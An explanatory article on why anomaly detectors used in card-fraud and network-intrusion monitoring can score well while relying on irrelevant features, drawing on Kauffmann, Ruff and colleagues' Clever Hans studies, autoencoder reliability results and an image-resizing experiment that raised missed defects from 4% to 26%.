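# Risks of deploying anomaly detectors without checks in fraud and intrusion detection

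## What is an anomaly detector, and what is a hidden shortcut?

An anomaly detector is a computer model that learns what normal cases look like and scores each new case by how much it differs from them. Banks use detectors on card payments, companies on network traffic, and manufacturers on product photographs, hoping that frauds, attacks and defects will stand out. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". An anomaly by this definition need not be harmful, and a harmful event need not be an anomaly. A holiday purchase in a distant country is anomalous but harmless, while a thief who buys groceries at the victim's usual supermarket may produce no anomaly at all. Anyone who uses a detector therefore assumes that unusual cases and harmful cases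 overlap enough for it to be useful.

Formally, p(x) is the probability density of normal cases, roughly how common cases like x are when nothing is wrong. An anomaly is any x for which p(x) ≤ τ, for some small cut-off τ. Nobody knows p for card payments, so a model has to estimate it from past data, or estimate something that ranks cases in the same order. Many detectors convert the estimate into an anomaly score that is higher for rarer cases, for example s(x) = −log p(x). The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every case that scores above it.

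### One card payment

Suppose a customer pays 180 euros in an electronics shop at 11 p.m. The raw record holds little more than the card, the terminal, the amount and the time. *Credit card fraud detection system*, part of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers of control for such a payment.

The terminal first checks the PIN, the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit, all within milliseconds. The payment must then pass blocking rules that fraud investigators have written by hand, such as one that refuses any internet payment on an unsecured website. These rules use only the information in the payment request, and they must raise very few false alarms because each one immediately blocks a genuine payment. A payment that passes the rules goes through, so in this design the later layers can only stop further fraud on the card.

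The system now adds context by computing features, the numerical inputs to a model, from the customer's history. The experiments in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Autoencoders and anomaly detection* use fifteen features. They include the amount, whether the payment was made at night or on a weekend, and how often and how much the customer paid over the past 1, 7 and 30 days. The others are the number of payments at the terminal and its risk rating over the same periods. This context is needed because, according to the Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, it is close to impossible to tell a fraudulent payment from a genuine one using the raw information alone.

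Two layers then score the payment. One is a set of scoring rules, also handwritten, that assign numbers to known patterns. For example, a payment might score 0.95 if the card's previous payment took place on another continent less than an hour earlier. The other layer is a data-driven model. In the handbook's standard design, this is a supervised classifier, a model trained on past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine, but an anomaly detector can do the same job. The handbook's example of a detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. It reproduces common kinds of payment almost unchanged but distorts rare kinds, so the size of the distortion serves as the anomaly score. On the handbook's simulated payments, the average distortion was about 27 times larger for frauds than for genuine payments.

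If the 180-euro payment scores above the threshold, the system may block the card or raise an alert. The alert goes to the last layer, a human investigator, who calls the cardholder and records the payment as genuine or fraudulent. That verdict becomes a label for later training. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and the Fraud Detection Handbook warns that they may start to ignore alerts when too many are false.

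### One network connection

Many intrusion detectors work on flows, which are summary records of single network connections. Zeek, an open-source network traffic monitor, writes these records. In an example from its documentation, one computer sent another on the same local network a request to look up an internet name. The exchange lasted 0.067 seconds, with 62 bytes sent and 141 received. The record also includes the ports, the protocol, the service and a code for the state of the connection.

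A detector can use these fields directly or compute others from them, such as the transfer rate (here about 3,000 bytes per second) or the number of lookups from the same computer in the past minute. The fields also reflect quirks of the recording software, and a model trained on them learns those quirks along with the patterns in the traffic. For example, Zeek's duration leaves out closing packets that carry no new data, and its byte counts can be inaccurate for large connections.

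As with the payment, the detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The system then cuts the connection, alerts a security analyst or stores the record for later review. A single name lookup would normally score low, but thousands from one computer may mean that someone is smuggling data out. Ruff and colleagues call such a set a collective anomaly. A detector that scores connections one at a time can miss it unless some features describe the neighbouring connections.

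### Why learn from normal cases?

Most research on card fraud trains models on examples of fraud, but these examples are hard to get. The Fraud Detection Handbook puts the share of frauds in real payment data at well under 1%. Ruff and colleagues write that in most uses of anomaly detection, the data have no labels at all. Where a few known anomalies exist, they seldom represent future ones, since anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly. *I know you're a fraud*, a study of card payments at a Greek bank, uses unsupervised detectors, which are trained without labels, because labels are expensive and supervised models do worse on unknown attack patterns. The study used a separate model of normal behaviour for each cardholder.

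An anomaly detector learns the limits of one group, the normal cases, and flags everything outside them. It may do this by estimating how densely normal cases fill each region of the data, by learning to reconstruct them, or by drawing a boundary around them. A supervised classifier instead uses examples of two groups to learn the boundary between them. An anomaly detector can in principle catch a kind of fraud that nobody has seen before, but its training gives it no information about what fraud is.

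The training data may also contain undetected frauds. If they make up a share η of the cases assumed to be normal, the model learns a mixture of (1 − η) parts normal cases and η parts fraud, and its boundary around normal cases can widen to include the frauds.

Working systems therefore combine methods. The five-layer design uses both handwritten rules and a trained model, and a bank can feed the anomaly score into a supervised classifier as one more feature. Investigators can read and rewrite the rules, but the Fraud Detection Handbook says that they cannot interpret the data-driven model or modify it by hand, so they have no direct way to see whether it relies on the wrong thing.

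### Hits, misses and false alarms

Operators judge a detector by counting. The table shows invented results for 10,000 payments, of which 100 are frauds.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

- Recall is the share of frauds that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false negative rate is the share that it misses: 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall and the false negative rate always sum to one.
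- The false positive rate is the share of harmless payments that it flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds: 80 of 278, or about 29%.

Some studies combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.42 here. Accuracy is of little use because only 1% of the payments in the table are frauds, so a detector that flagged nothing would still be about 99% accurate. The share of frauds among all payments is called the base rate. When it is this low, most alarms can be false even with a false positive rate of only 2%.

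All the figures in the list depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more fraud but also disturbs more honest customers. Ruff and colleagues advise drawing the normal region tightly where a missed anomaly does serious harm, as in fraud detection, but warn that this raises many false alarms in systems that produce a lot of data. Payment and network monitoring often have both features, so any threshold involves a difficult trade-off between missed anomalies and false alarms.

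Researchers use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Average precision also covers all thresholds, but it averages the precision reached at different levels of recall and so penalises false alarms much more heavily when frauds are rare.

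A detector can look good on AUC but poor on average precision. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's simulated payments, a supervised neural network reached an AUC of 0.859, and an autoencoder trained without labels reached 0.836. Their average precision was 0.646 and 0.18, respectively. Adding the autoencoder's score to the network as an extra feature barely changed the network's results (AUC 0.861, average precision 0.651). This was one small experiment on artificial data, and the autoencoder was basic, with a middle layer wider than its input, so a better design might narrow the gap. The result still suggests that AUC alone is a poor basis for choosing a fraud detector.

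These measures all record how often a detector is right, whatever the reason for its high scores, so a detector can do well on them for a bad reason.

### Clever Hans

The standard example of being right for a bad reason is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and an expert commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see and what the questioner knew. His book *Clever Hans* reports that 90 to 100% of the answers were correct when the questioner knew the solution, and at most 10% when he did not. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 in which he could not. Hans began to tap when questioners bent slightly forward after asking a problem.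 He stopped when they unintentionally jerked their heads up, by a barely visible amount, as the count reached the right number.

In a less famous earlier test, the blinders were too small, so in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, as von Osten did, would have put the horse's success rate in such trials at about one half and concluded that the horse needed no visual cue.

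Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name "Clever Hans effect" for a correct prediction based on the wrong features. Such a feature is a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the available data but has no dependable link to what the detector is meant to find. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines this more precisely by separating the inputs that are relevant to a model's task from those that are not. A correlation between an irrelevant input and the target is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model relies on such a correlation to make decisions. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as when most pictures of waterbirds show water. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The survey also cites a case closer to industrial monitoring, in which models predicting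 the quality of sheet-metal parts from sensor data relied more on production speed than on the forces applied to the metal.

In a made-up example, most of the confirmed frauds in a bank's records came through one payment processor, whose software set the seconds to zero in every payment's timestamp. A classifier trained on those records could catch most frauds by the zero seconds alone. It would do just as well in a test that used payments from the same records. If the processor then fixed its timestamps, the frauds would continue without the pattern the classifier relied on. An anomaly detector trains without labels, so it can't learn this correlation, but it can still give a fraud a high score because an irrelevant field looks odd, and the test will count that as a success.

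Detectors also miss frauds for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Some frauds resemble genuine payments in every field the bank records. These misses are random error, and a fair test measures their rate in advance. A detector that misses 20% of frauds in the test will keep missing about 20% as long as the data stay similar. If the detector relies on a shortcut, however, the test result itself is misleading.

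A badly set threshold is a less serious fault than a hidden shortcut. The scores still rank most frauds above most harmless payments, so moving the threshold fixes the problem. When a shortcut disappears from the data, frauds can fall in the ranking until they are mixed in with the harmless payments. Lowering the threshold then catches them, but it also produces many more false alarms.

Deliberate evasion requires an opponent, such as a thief who keeps each purchase below the cardholder's usual amount, but a shortcut can fail without one, for example after an ordinary software update. A thief who discovers a shortcut can also exploit it, and an attacker can create one by tampering with the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists such tampering among the origins of spurious correlations.

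### The warning and its scope

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), from a machine-learning group at the Technical University of Berlin, warned against "an unrestrained use of existing anomaly detection models" in practical applications, especially safety-critical tasks. They examined three kinds of detector on images of handwritten digits and manufactured products. With each kind, they found cases where the detector reached a correct verdict by relying on the wrong part of the image. They did not test payments or network traffic, so applying their warning to fraud and intrusion detection requires further argument. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) added that standard validation does not reveal the flaw, which may surface only after deployment. Their evidence also came from images,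 including photographs for product inspection.

Neither paper defines unrestricted deployment, but it can be read as using a detector without checking what it relies on, limiting where its verdicts count, or watching for misses. An example would be a bank that chose a detector on its AUC, let it block cards on its own, and learned of missed frauds only from customers' complaints. The handbook's five-layer system is more careful, since investigators verify alerts before anyone labels a payment as fraud. However, only a rule or model can raise an alert. Once investigators know a card is compromised, they also check its other recent payments, which uncovers some misses, but a stolen card that never triggers an alert does not reach them this way.

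## Why do anomaly detectors rely on the wrong features?

A supervised classifier usually picks up shortcuts from its labels, but an anomaly detector trained only on normal cases has no labels to learn them from. Kauffmann and colleagues argued in 2020 that its shortcuts come mainly from the detector's structure, meaning the formula or network that turns a case into an anomaly score. They based this on an experiment with images and an analysis of three common types of detector.

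### Three ways to compute an anomaly score

A kernel density estimator places a small bump of probability on every training case and adds the bumps together. A new case counts as normal if it lies where the bumps pile up. Let x₁ to x_N be the training cases, and let dⱼ = ‖x − xⱼ‖² be the squared distance from the new case x to training case j. Apart from constants, the anomaly score is

s(x) = −(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γdⱼ).

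A larger γ makes the bumps narrower. The formula is a soft minimum of the distances, so all training cases contribute to the score when γ is small, but the nearest one determines almost all of it when γ is large.

An autoencoder reconstructs its input x as r(x), and its score is the squared reconstruction error, s(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖². A deep one-class model uses a neural network φ to compute learned features of x, such as edges and textures. Normal cases should be close to the origin, where every feature is zero, so the score is the squared distance from the origin, s(x) = ‖φ(x)‖².

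All three formulas contain a squared distance, which adds up the squared differences in every feature, whether or not the feature has anything to do with fraud or defects. Features with larger numerical ranges count for more in this sum. Ruff and colleagues trained a detector to find thyroid disease from medical records with six measurements each. Rescaling the measurements to similar ranges raised their best AUC on validation data from 0.839 to 0.986. Both figures are rough because the validation data included only nine sick patients, but the same problem arises with other kinds of data. In unscaled payment data, an amount in euros would outweigh a night-time flag that is either 0 or 1. Rescaling is routine, but it gives every feature equal weight, which is also arbitrary.

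### An experiment on digits and products

Kauffmann and colleagues used two image datasets that show where each anomaly is. MNIST-C adds fifteen kinds of corruption, such as blur, stripes and fog, to a standard set of handwritten digits. MVTec has photographs of fifteen types of products and materials, including bottles, zippers and wood, with the defective pixels marked by hand.

The researchers trained a kernel density estimator, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model on each collection. The deep model took its features from a network already trained to classify letters (for the digits) or general photographs (for the products). They also tuned this model's last step on data that included some anomalies.

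They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to attribute each score to the input pixels. The method works backwards from the score through the model, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs that produced it. For the autoencoder, the result is the squared error at each pixel. For the kernel density estimator, the method divides the score first among the training images, giving the nearest ones the largest shares, and then among the pixels. The deep model needs a longer chain of approximations.

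The researchers measured explanation accuracy as the cosine similarity between the attribution map and a map of the anomaly's true location. It is 100% if the two maps are proportional and 0% if they do not overlap. Their Clever Hans score is the detection accuracy, measured as AUC, minus the explanation accuracy. On toothbrushes, the deep model had an AUC of 96.4 and a Clever Hans score of 76.0, so its explanation accuracy was 20.4. It gave defective toothbrushes higher anomaly scores than good ones almost every time, but mostly because of pixels outside the defects or in only a small part of them. The table gives the class with the highest Clever Hans score for each detector, with all figures in percent.

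| Images | Detector | Class | AUC | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-C | Kernel density | Dotted line | 68.5 | 36.6 | 31.9 |
| MNIST-C | Autoencoder | Shear | 69.6 | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| MNIST-C | Deep one-class | Stripe | 100.0 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| MVTec | Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| MVTec | Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| MVTec | Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

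The detectors also had an AUC worse than guessing in 19 of the 90 combinations of detector and class. The kernel density estimator scored 5.0 on rescaled digits and 8.0 and 8.1 on two kinds of blur, so it nearly always rated the corrupted digit as more normal than an intact one. The deep model scored 13.7 on changed brightness and 17.4 on fog, both of which the autoencoder detected perfectly. On MVTec, the worst results were 33.3 for kernel density on metal nuts and 35.0 for the autoencoder on zippers.

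### What can a low match mean?

The Clever Hans score subtracts a measure of overlap from a measure of ranking, and the two have no common unit. A detector that guesses at random, and whose attributions miss the anomaly completely, gets a score of 50, which is higher than any score the kernel density estimator got on MNIST-C. The estimator's third-highest score was 31.0, for spattered digits, but its AUC there was only 44.5, which is worse than chance, so there was little success to explain.

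A good detector can also get a high Clever Hans score. Suppose it ranks every defect correctly and its attribution lies entirely inside the defect, spread evenly over a quarter of the marked pixels. The cosine similarity is then √(1/4), or 50%, and the Clever Hans score is again 50. The similarity also depends on the size of the defect. An attribution spread evenly over the whole image gets about 20% if the defect covers 4% of the image, and 50% if it covers a quarter. Explanation accuracies for toothbrushes and bottles are therefore hard to compare.

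Ruff and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the 2020 one, tried to repair the kernel density estimator for wood by making it blur the images horizontally, which weakened the vertical grain but left the defects intact. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.38, while the AUC fell from 94.7 to 87. The Clever Hans score would fall by about 12 points, but nearly 8 of those come from the lower AUC. Ruff and colleagues interpret that AUC as a more realistic estimate of performance on new wood. They may be right, but they report no test on new wood.

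The ground-truth locations of anomalies are also questionable for some classes. For MNIST-C, Ruff and colleagues describe the ground truth as the squared difference between the digit before and after corruption. A sheared digit therefore counts as anomalous partly where the original strokes were, even though no detector has seen the original. The autoencoder had its worst MNIST-C Clever Hans score on shear. Ruff and colleagues also note that nobody has settled what an attribution should highlight when the anomaly is something missing.

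Another problem is the attribution method. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) object that popular methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, give weight to "suppressors", features that have no statistical link to the target. Suppose one meter shows the quantity of interest minus an unrelated disturbance, and a second meter shows the disturbance alone. The best model adds the two readings, so the second meter gets as much weight as the first even though it is useless by itself. A customer's usual spending plays a similar role in fraud detection, since it does not indicate fraud but helps a model judge whether a payment is unusually large. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of test images for attribution methods, gives another example, an image background that captures the general lighting.

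This objection could apply to some of the deep model's attributions, but not to those of the kernel density estimator, which adds up squared differences and cannot use one pixel to correct another. Haufe and colleagues also worked with supervised models, which have a target that determines what to correct for.

Overlap with an expert's markings measures whether an attribution looks plausible, not whether it describes what drives the model. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a study of medical images, tried attributions restricted to the marked region. These attributions placed no weight outside the region, but they did not do well on any dataset in a test that removes the highlighted pixels and measures how the model's output changes.

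An attribution also divides up the whole score, whereas AUC depends only on differences between scores. Suppose grain adds 100 points, give or take 2, to every plank's score, and a hole adds 10. The attribution for a plank with a hole would assign over 90% of the score to grain, even though the hole would be why the detector ranked that plank above the good ones. The detector would be right for a mostly good reason, but it would still be fragile. A camera that softened the grain could lower every score by more than 10 points, and defective planks would then fall below the threshold.

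The Clever Hans score is therefore better for finding suspicious cases than for measuring how bad they are. Readers can also check the argument about structure without it, by looking at how each type of detector computes its anomaly score.

### Kernel density: distance from an average case

The argument for kernel density estimation starts from the concentration of distances, which means that the distances between pairs of cases become nearly equal in data with many features. *CFOF* (2019), a paper on anomaly scores, gives the average squared distance between two cases as 2mσ², where m is the number of features and σ is the standard deviation of each. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the typical deviation from this average is √(2/m) times the average. That is about 37% for the fifteen payment features in the Fraud Detection Handbook, 5% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST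 digit, and 0.4% for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Distances between real images vary more than this because neighbouring pixels are correlated.

Kauffmann and colleagues used this effect to simplify the score. Their derivation, slightly shortened here, has four steps, in which d̄ is the average of the distances d₁ to d_N.

1. Taking d̄ out of the sum gives s(x) = d̄ − (1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ(dⱼ − d̄)). This is exact.
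2. If the distances are nearly equal, each γ(dⱼ − d̄) is close to zero. For t close to zero, exp(t) ≈ 1 + t, so the sum becomes N − γ Σⱼ(dⱼ − d̄).
3. Deviations from an average add up to zero, which leaves only N. The score is now s(x) ≈ d̄ − (log N)/γ.
4. The average squared distance from x to the training cases equals the squared distance from x to their mean μ, plus the spread of the training cases around μ. That spread and (log N)/γ are the same for every x, so s(x) ≈ ‖x − μ‖² + constant.

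The detector then compares each case with a single average case, so it can no longer recognise several separate kinds of normal case, which is the purpose of kernel density estimation. If half of a bank's customers made many small payments and the other half made a few large ones, the detector would rate a customer halfway between them as the most normal, even if no such customer existed.

The heatmaps fit this account. They highlighted the wood grain far more strongly than the small holes that were the actual defects, and on digits crossed by a dotted line, they highlighted the whole digit along with the line. Distance from the mean may also explain the failures on blurred digits, because blurring a digit probably moves it closer to the average of all digits.

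However, the second step is justified only if γ(dⱼ − d̄) is small. Concentration makes the deviations small relative to d̄, but in absolute terms they grow with the number of features. The approximation therefore holds only if γ is small enough, meaning that the bumps are wide. Kauffmann and colleagues chose the width that made held-out normal images most likely. *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (Biroli and Mézard, 2024) analysed a closely related criterion mathematically. In the cases it covered, the best bumps were so narrow that a few of the nearest training cases dominated the sum. In its example with 51 features and 164 training cases, this implies typical values of γ(dⱼ − d̄) above 4, where 1 + t is a very poor approximation to exp(t). The data were artificial and normally distributed, so this does not prove that the derivation fails for photographs of wood, but it does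 mean that the 2020 detector may have compared each plank with its nearest neighbours and not with the mean.

The grain would be a problem either way, because no two planks have the same grain. A new plank differs slightly from its nearest neighbour all over, and these small differences add up. Suppose a defect changes 100 pixels by 1 unit each, and 50,000 background pixels differ by 0.02 units each. The defect adds 100 to the squared distance and the background adds 20. If the detector summed absolute differences instead of squared ones, the background would add 1,000 and the defect would still add 100.

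In their 2024 follow-up, Kauffmann and colleagues found this pattern in a detector based on distances to nearby training images. The detector classified defects with an F1 score above 0.9 in five MVTec categories, and most of the attribution fell on the defects. But a noticeable part fell on the background, mainly on its finest detail, and the researchers blamed this part for the defects the detector missed after the image resizing method changed.

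The number of features is only part of the problem. *The Curse Revisited* (2021), a mathematical study of distances in noisy data, argues that the nearest neighbours can still be the right ones even when noise makes up most of the distance. These detectors do worse when irrelevant variation is large compared with the anomaly. This can happen even in payment data with fifteen features, although the reduction to the mean is much less likely there.

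### Autoencoders: hard to reproduce is not the same as abnormal

An autoencoder gives a high anomaly score to whatever it reproduces badly. In one 2020 example, a bottle photographed from above had a large contamination in the middle, but the score came from very fine detail on the outer part of the bottle. According to Kauffmann and colleagues, the network could reproduce the contamination more easily than some of the normal patterns near the rim. In another example, a corruption turned the inside of a digit from white to black and left only an outline. The autoencoder detected this corruption perfectly (AUC 100), but only the contour contributed to the score. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to reconstructions that lie far from any normal image. The difference between such a reconstruction and the input is a poor indicator of what is abnormal in the input.

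The same weakness can cause missed anomalies. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that some autoencoders reproduce certain cases perfectly no matter how far these lie from the training data. A linear autoencoder finds the flat surface that best fits the normal cases and projects every input onto it, so an input already on the surface has zero error. If all normal cases have two equal features, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), then (1000, 1000) also has zero error. In a payment system, the two features might be the number of payments in a day and their total amount. A thief who made a hundred payments of ordinary size would keep the usual ratio between them and could get a low anomaly score.

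Most modern autoencoders are non-linear, but many use ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive inputs unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units may stop switching on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on artificial two-column tables and found that they reconstructed points almost perfectly across large areas outside the data. Networks with smooth sigmoid units did better, but they reconstructed some points between two clusters of normal cases too well.

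The researchers also trained an autoencoder on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched for an input that would fool it. They found one that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. This shows that such inputs exist, but it doesn't show that they are common, because the researchers had to search for them and the problem did not appear in every run. Whether it appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random starting point of training. In some runs it vanished after one pass through the data and returned after the next.

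An "identity shortcut" in an autoencoder is different from the shortcuts discussed so far. *BoRAD* (2026) uses the term for a network that copies its input without learning what normal cases look like, so it reproduces anomalies intact as well. The usual protection is a narrow middle layer, which the Fraud Detection Handbook's autoencoder lacks. But a narrow layer is not enough, since Bouman and Heskes fooled a digit autoencoder that squeezed each image into just two numbers.

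### Deep one-class models: features made for another job

A deep one-class model can only detect what its features represent. A network that recognises objects or letters must ignore many differences between images, such as small shifts, but an anomaly may be one of those differences. Kauffmann and colleagues write that the feature map almost surely compresses some of the many ways a case can be anomalous.

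On zipper images, the deep model's attributions concentrated on the border between the fabric and the white background, although the defect was an opening in the zipper. The stripe corruption turned the border of the digit image from black to white, but the model's score came from the edges of the stripes and not at all from the outermost pixels. Its AUC was still 100. The model's poor results on brightness and fog may have the same cause, since overall brightness helps little in classifying letters, the task the network performs.

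These features also have large advantages. Averaged over the fifteen MVTec classes, the deep model's AUC was about 88, against 64 for kernel density and 63 for the autoencoder. This is awkward for an operator because the detector that looked best in tests also had the highest Clever Hans scores.

### Would several detectors correct each other?

Kauffmann and colleagues proposed averaging the three detectors because each has different weaknesses. They first rescaled each detector's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images, then averaged them into a combined score. They describe this as a soft version of a logical "or", in which a case is anomalous if any detector flags it.

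On MVTec, the combined detector had a lower AUC than the deep model alone, but also a lower Clever Hans score. Kauffmann and colleagues rank it first when both measures are considered. That ranking depends on how much weight the Clever Hans score gets, and the score has the problems described above. They concede that the combined attributions were still relatively far from the true locations of the defects, though they covered a wider range of features and overlapped with the defects more often. They therefore expect the combined detector to generalise better, but did not test it on changed data.

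Averaging detectors' scores is a rather weak way to flag a case that any one of them finds anomalous. If one detector puts a case 3 standard deviations above the mean and the other two put it at the mean, the combined score is only 1. Averaging also can't remove a weakness that most of the detectors share, and their weaknesses overlap. Wood and grid were among the three classes with the highest Clever Hans scores for both kernel density and the autoencoder, and zipper was among the top three for both kernel density and the deep model.

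### Is the structure or the data to blame?

The remedy depends on the cause. If the shortcut comes from the data, an operator can clean the data or collect more varied cases. If it comes from the detector's structure, more data of the same kind will not help, and the operator has to change the detector.

The best evidence that a detector's structure matters is that the three detectors used different parts of the image after training on the same normal images. Ruff and colleagues show this with one striped digit. Kernel density highlighted the stripes and parts of the digit, the deep model mainly highlighted vertical edges, and the autoencoder added spurious marks in the corners. All three detected this corruption perfectly. Kauffmann and colleagues did not test what happens when the detector stays the same and the training data change, so their claim that structure matters more than data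 rests on the analysis of the formulas, not on a measurement of both.

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, describe a case where the shortcut came from the data. They used a well-known photo collection in which about a fifth of the horse pictures have a watermark in the lower left corner. Earlier researchers had found that a supervised classifier recognised horses by the watermark and failed without it. Liznerski and colleagues trained a deep one-class model with horses as the anomalies and a large collection of other photographs as the normal cases. The model's anomaly score is the sum of the values in a coarse heatmap, so the experiment does not depend on a separate attribution method.

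In some pictures, the watermark scored high and the rest of the image scored low. Bars, grids and fences also scored high, since many of the horses were jumping over bars or standing in fenced areas. Liznerski and colleagues point out that the model had no information showing that these features would be undesirable in use. They showed example heatmaps but did not measure how much worse detection was without the watermarks.

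This experiment does not refute the claim about structure, because the model was trained differently. Liznerski and colleagues gave it images labelled as anomalous and trained it to score them higher, so it learned a shortcut the way a supervised classifier does. A detector trained only on normal images could not have learned to associate watermarks with horses.

Even when a detector is trained without anomalies, its test data can be misleading. Ruff and colleagues explain their result on wood by a spurious correlation in the test set between the defects and the detector's reaction to the grain. If that reaction had been equally strong in all planks, it could not have produced an AUC of 94.7. Either the grain differed between good and defective planks, or the defects themselves made the difference in the ranking and the detector relied on grain less than its heatmap suggests. The detector's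 structure explains why it reacts to grain at all, but the data determine whether that reaction helps or hurts on a particular test.

In the conclusion of the 2024 follow-up, Kauffmann and colleagues repeat that the effects arise less from the data than from the model and its training method. They attribute the effects in anomaly detectors to a lack of the filtering that supervised networks learn, which suppresses fine noise. But when discussing image models trained without labels, they name uneven data as a cause alongside the training method.

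The faults a bank's detector is likely to have depend largely on how the bank uses its confirmed frauds. If the bank trains the detector only on ordinary payments, the most likely faults are structural, such as a badly scaled feature or a blind spot far from the training data. If it adds known frauds to the training data, the detector can also learn whatever those frauds happen to share, such as a payment processor. Using the frauds only to choose between detectors or settings carries a milder form of the same risk, because the bank may pick the version that happens to react to the processor.

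## What happens when the input data change after deployment?

A detector that relies on irrelevant features can work well until those features change. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They built detectors from product photographs, then replaced the software routine that shrinks the photographs with a better one. Their main detector missed 4% of defective products before the change and 26% after it.

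### A detector that reacts to fine detail

The main detector, D2Neighbors, compares each new photograph with stored photographs of good products by computing a soft minimum of the squared distances, as the kernel density estimator does. The researchers tuned it so that, on average, about a quarter of the stored photographs effectively shared the weight in a score. Each photograph has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so each squared distance is the sum of 150,528 squared differences. The study used five MVTec categories: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

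The researchers traced the background's share of the scores to fine detail by dividing the scores by frequency as well as by pixel. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that capture gradual changes in brightness to fine ones that capture differences between adjacent pixels. If v₁, v₂ and so on are these patterns, scaled to length one and at right angles to each other, the squared distance between a new image x and a stored image u is

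‖x − u‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · (x − u))².

Each term is the contribution of one frequency, and the terms add up exactly to the original distance, so the division leaves the detector's output unchanged. The researchers could also combine the two kinds of attribution to see where in the image each band of frequencies contributed.

The real defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies. The highest frequencies showed details that good products also have: the border of the bottle, the text on the capsule, specks on the pill, stripes in the wood and single bristles of the toothbrush.

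### A better resizing routine

The original routine, nearest-neighbour interpolation, shrinks a photograph by copying some of its pixels and discarding the rest, which is fast but leaves the image grainy. The replacement uses antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels and so averages out much of the grain. This replacement is the default in torchvision, a widely used image library. The detectors, which had learned from the grainy photographs, were then given smooth ones without being retrained.

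The table shows the F1 scores before and after the change. The first three rows are for versions of D2Neighbors that measure distance differently. PatchCore is a more sophisticated detector that compares small patches of an image.

| Detector | Average | Bottle | Capsule | Pill | Toothbrush | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.67 |
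| Absolute differences | 0.93 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.71 |
| Fourth powers | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.78 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.89 → 0.64 | 0.98 → 0.96 |

The F1 scores from before the change are less impressive than they look. Most MVTec test images show defective products, including 109 of the 132 capsules, so a detector that flagged every capsule would have an F1 score of about 0.90. The rise in the false negative rate from 4% to 26% shows the damage more clearly.

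### How a cleaner image hides a defect

Better data can make detection worse. Suppose a detector adds up the squared differences between a new photograph and one stored photograph of a good product. Grain in each photograph adds 50 to the score, so a good product scores 100. The operator sets the threshold at 110, so the detector catches any defect that adds more than 10.

The new routine then averages 16 original pixels into each pixel of the small image. If the grain is random, averaging divides its contribution by 16, from 50 to about 3. The stored photograph still has its old grain.

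| Product | Resizing | Stored grain | New grain | Defect | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Old | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | No |
| Small defect | Old | 50 | 50 | 20 | 120 | Yes |
| Large defect | Old | 50 | 50 | 80 | 180 | Yes |
| Good | New | 50 | 3 | 0 | 53 | No |
| Small defect | New | 50 | 3 | 20 | 73 | No |
| Large defect | New | 50 | 3 | 80 | 133 | Yes |

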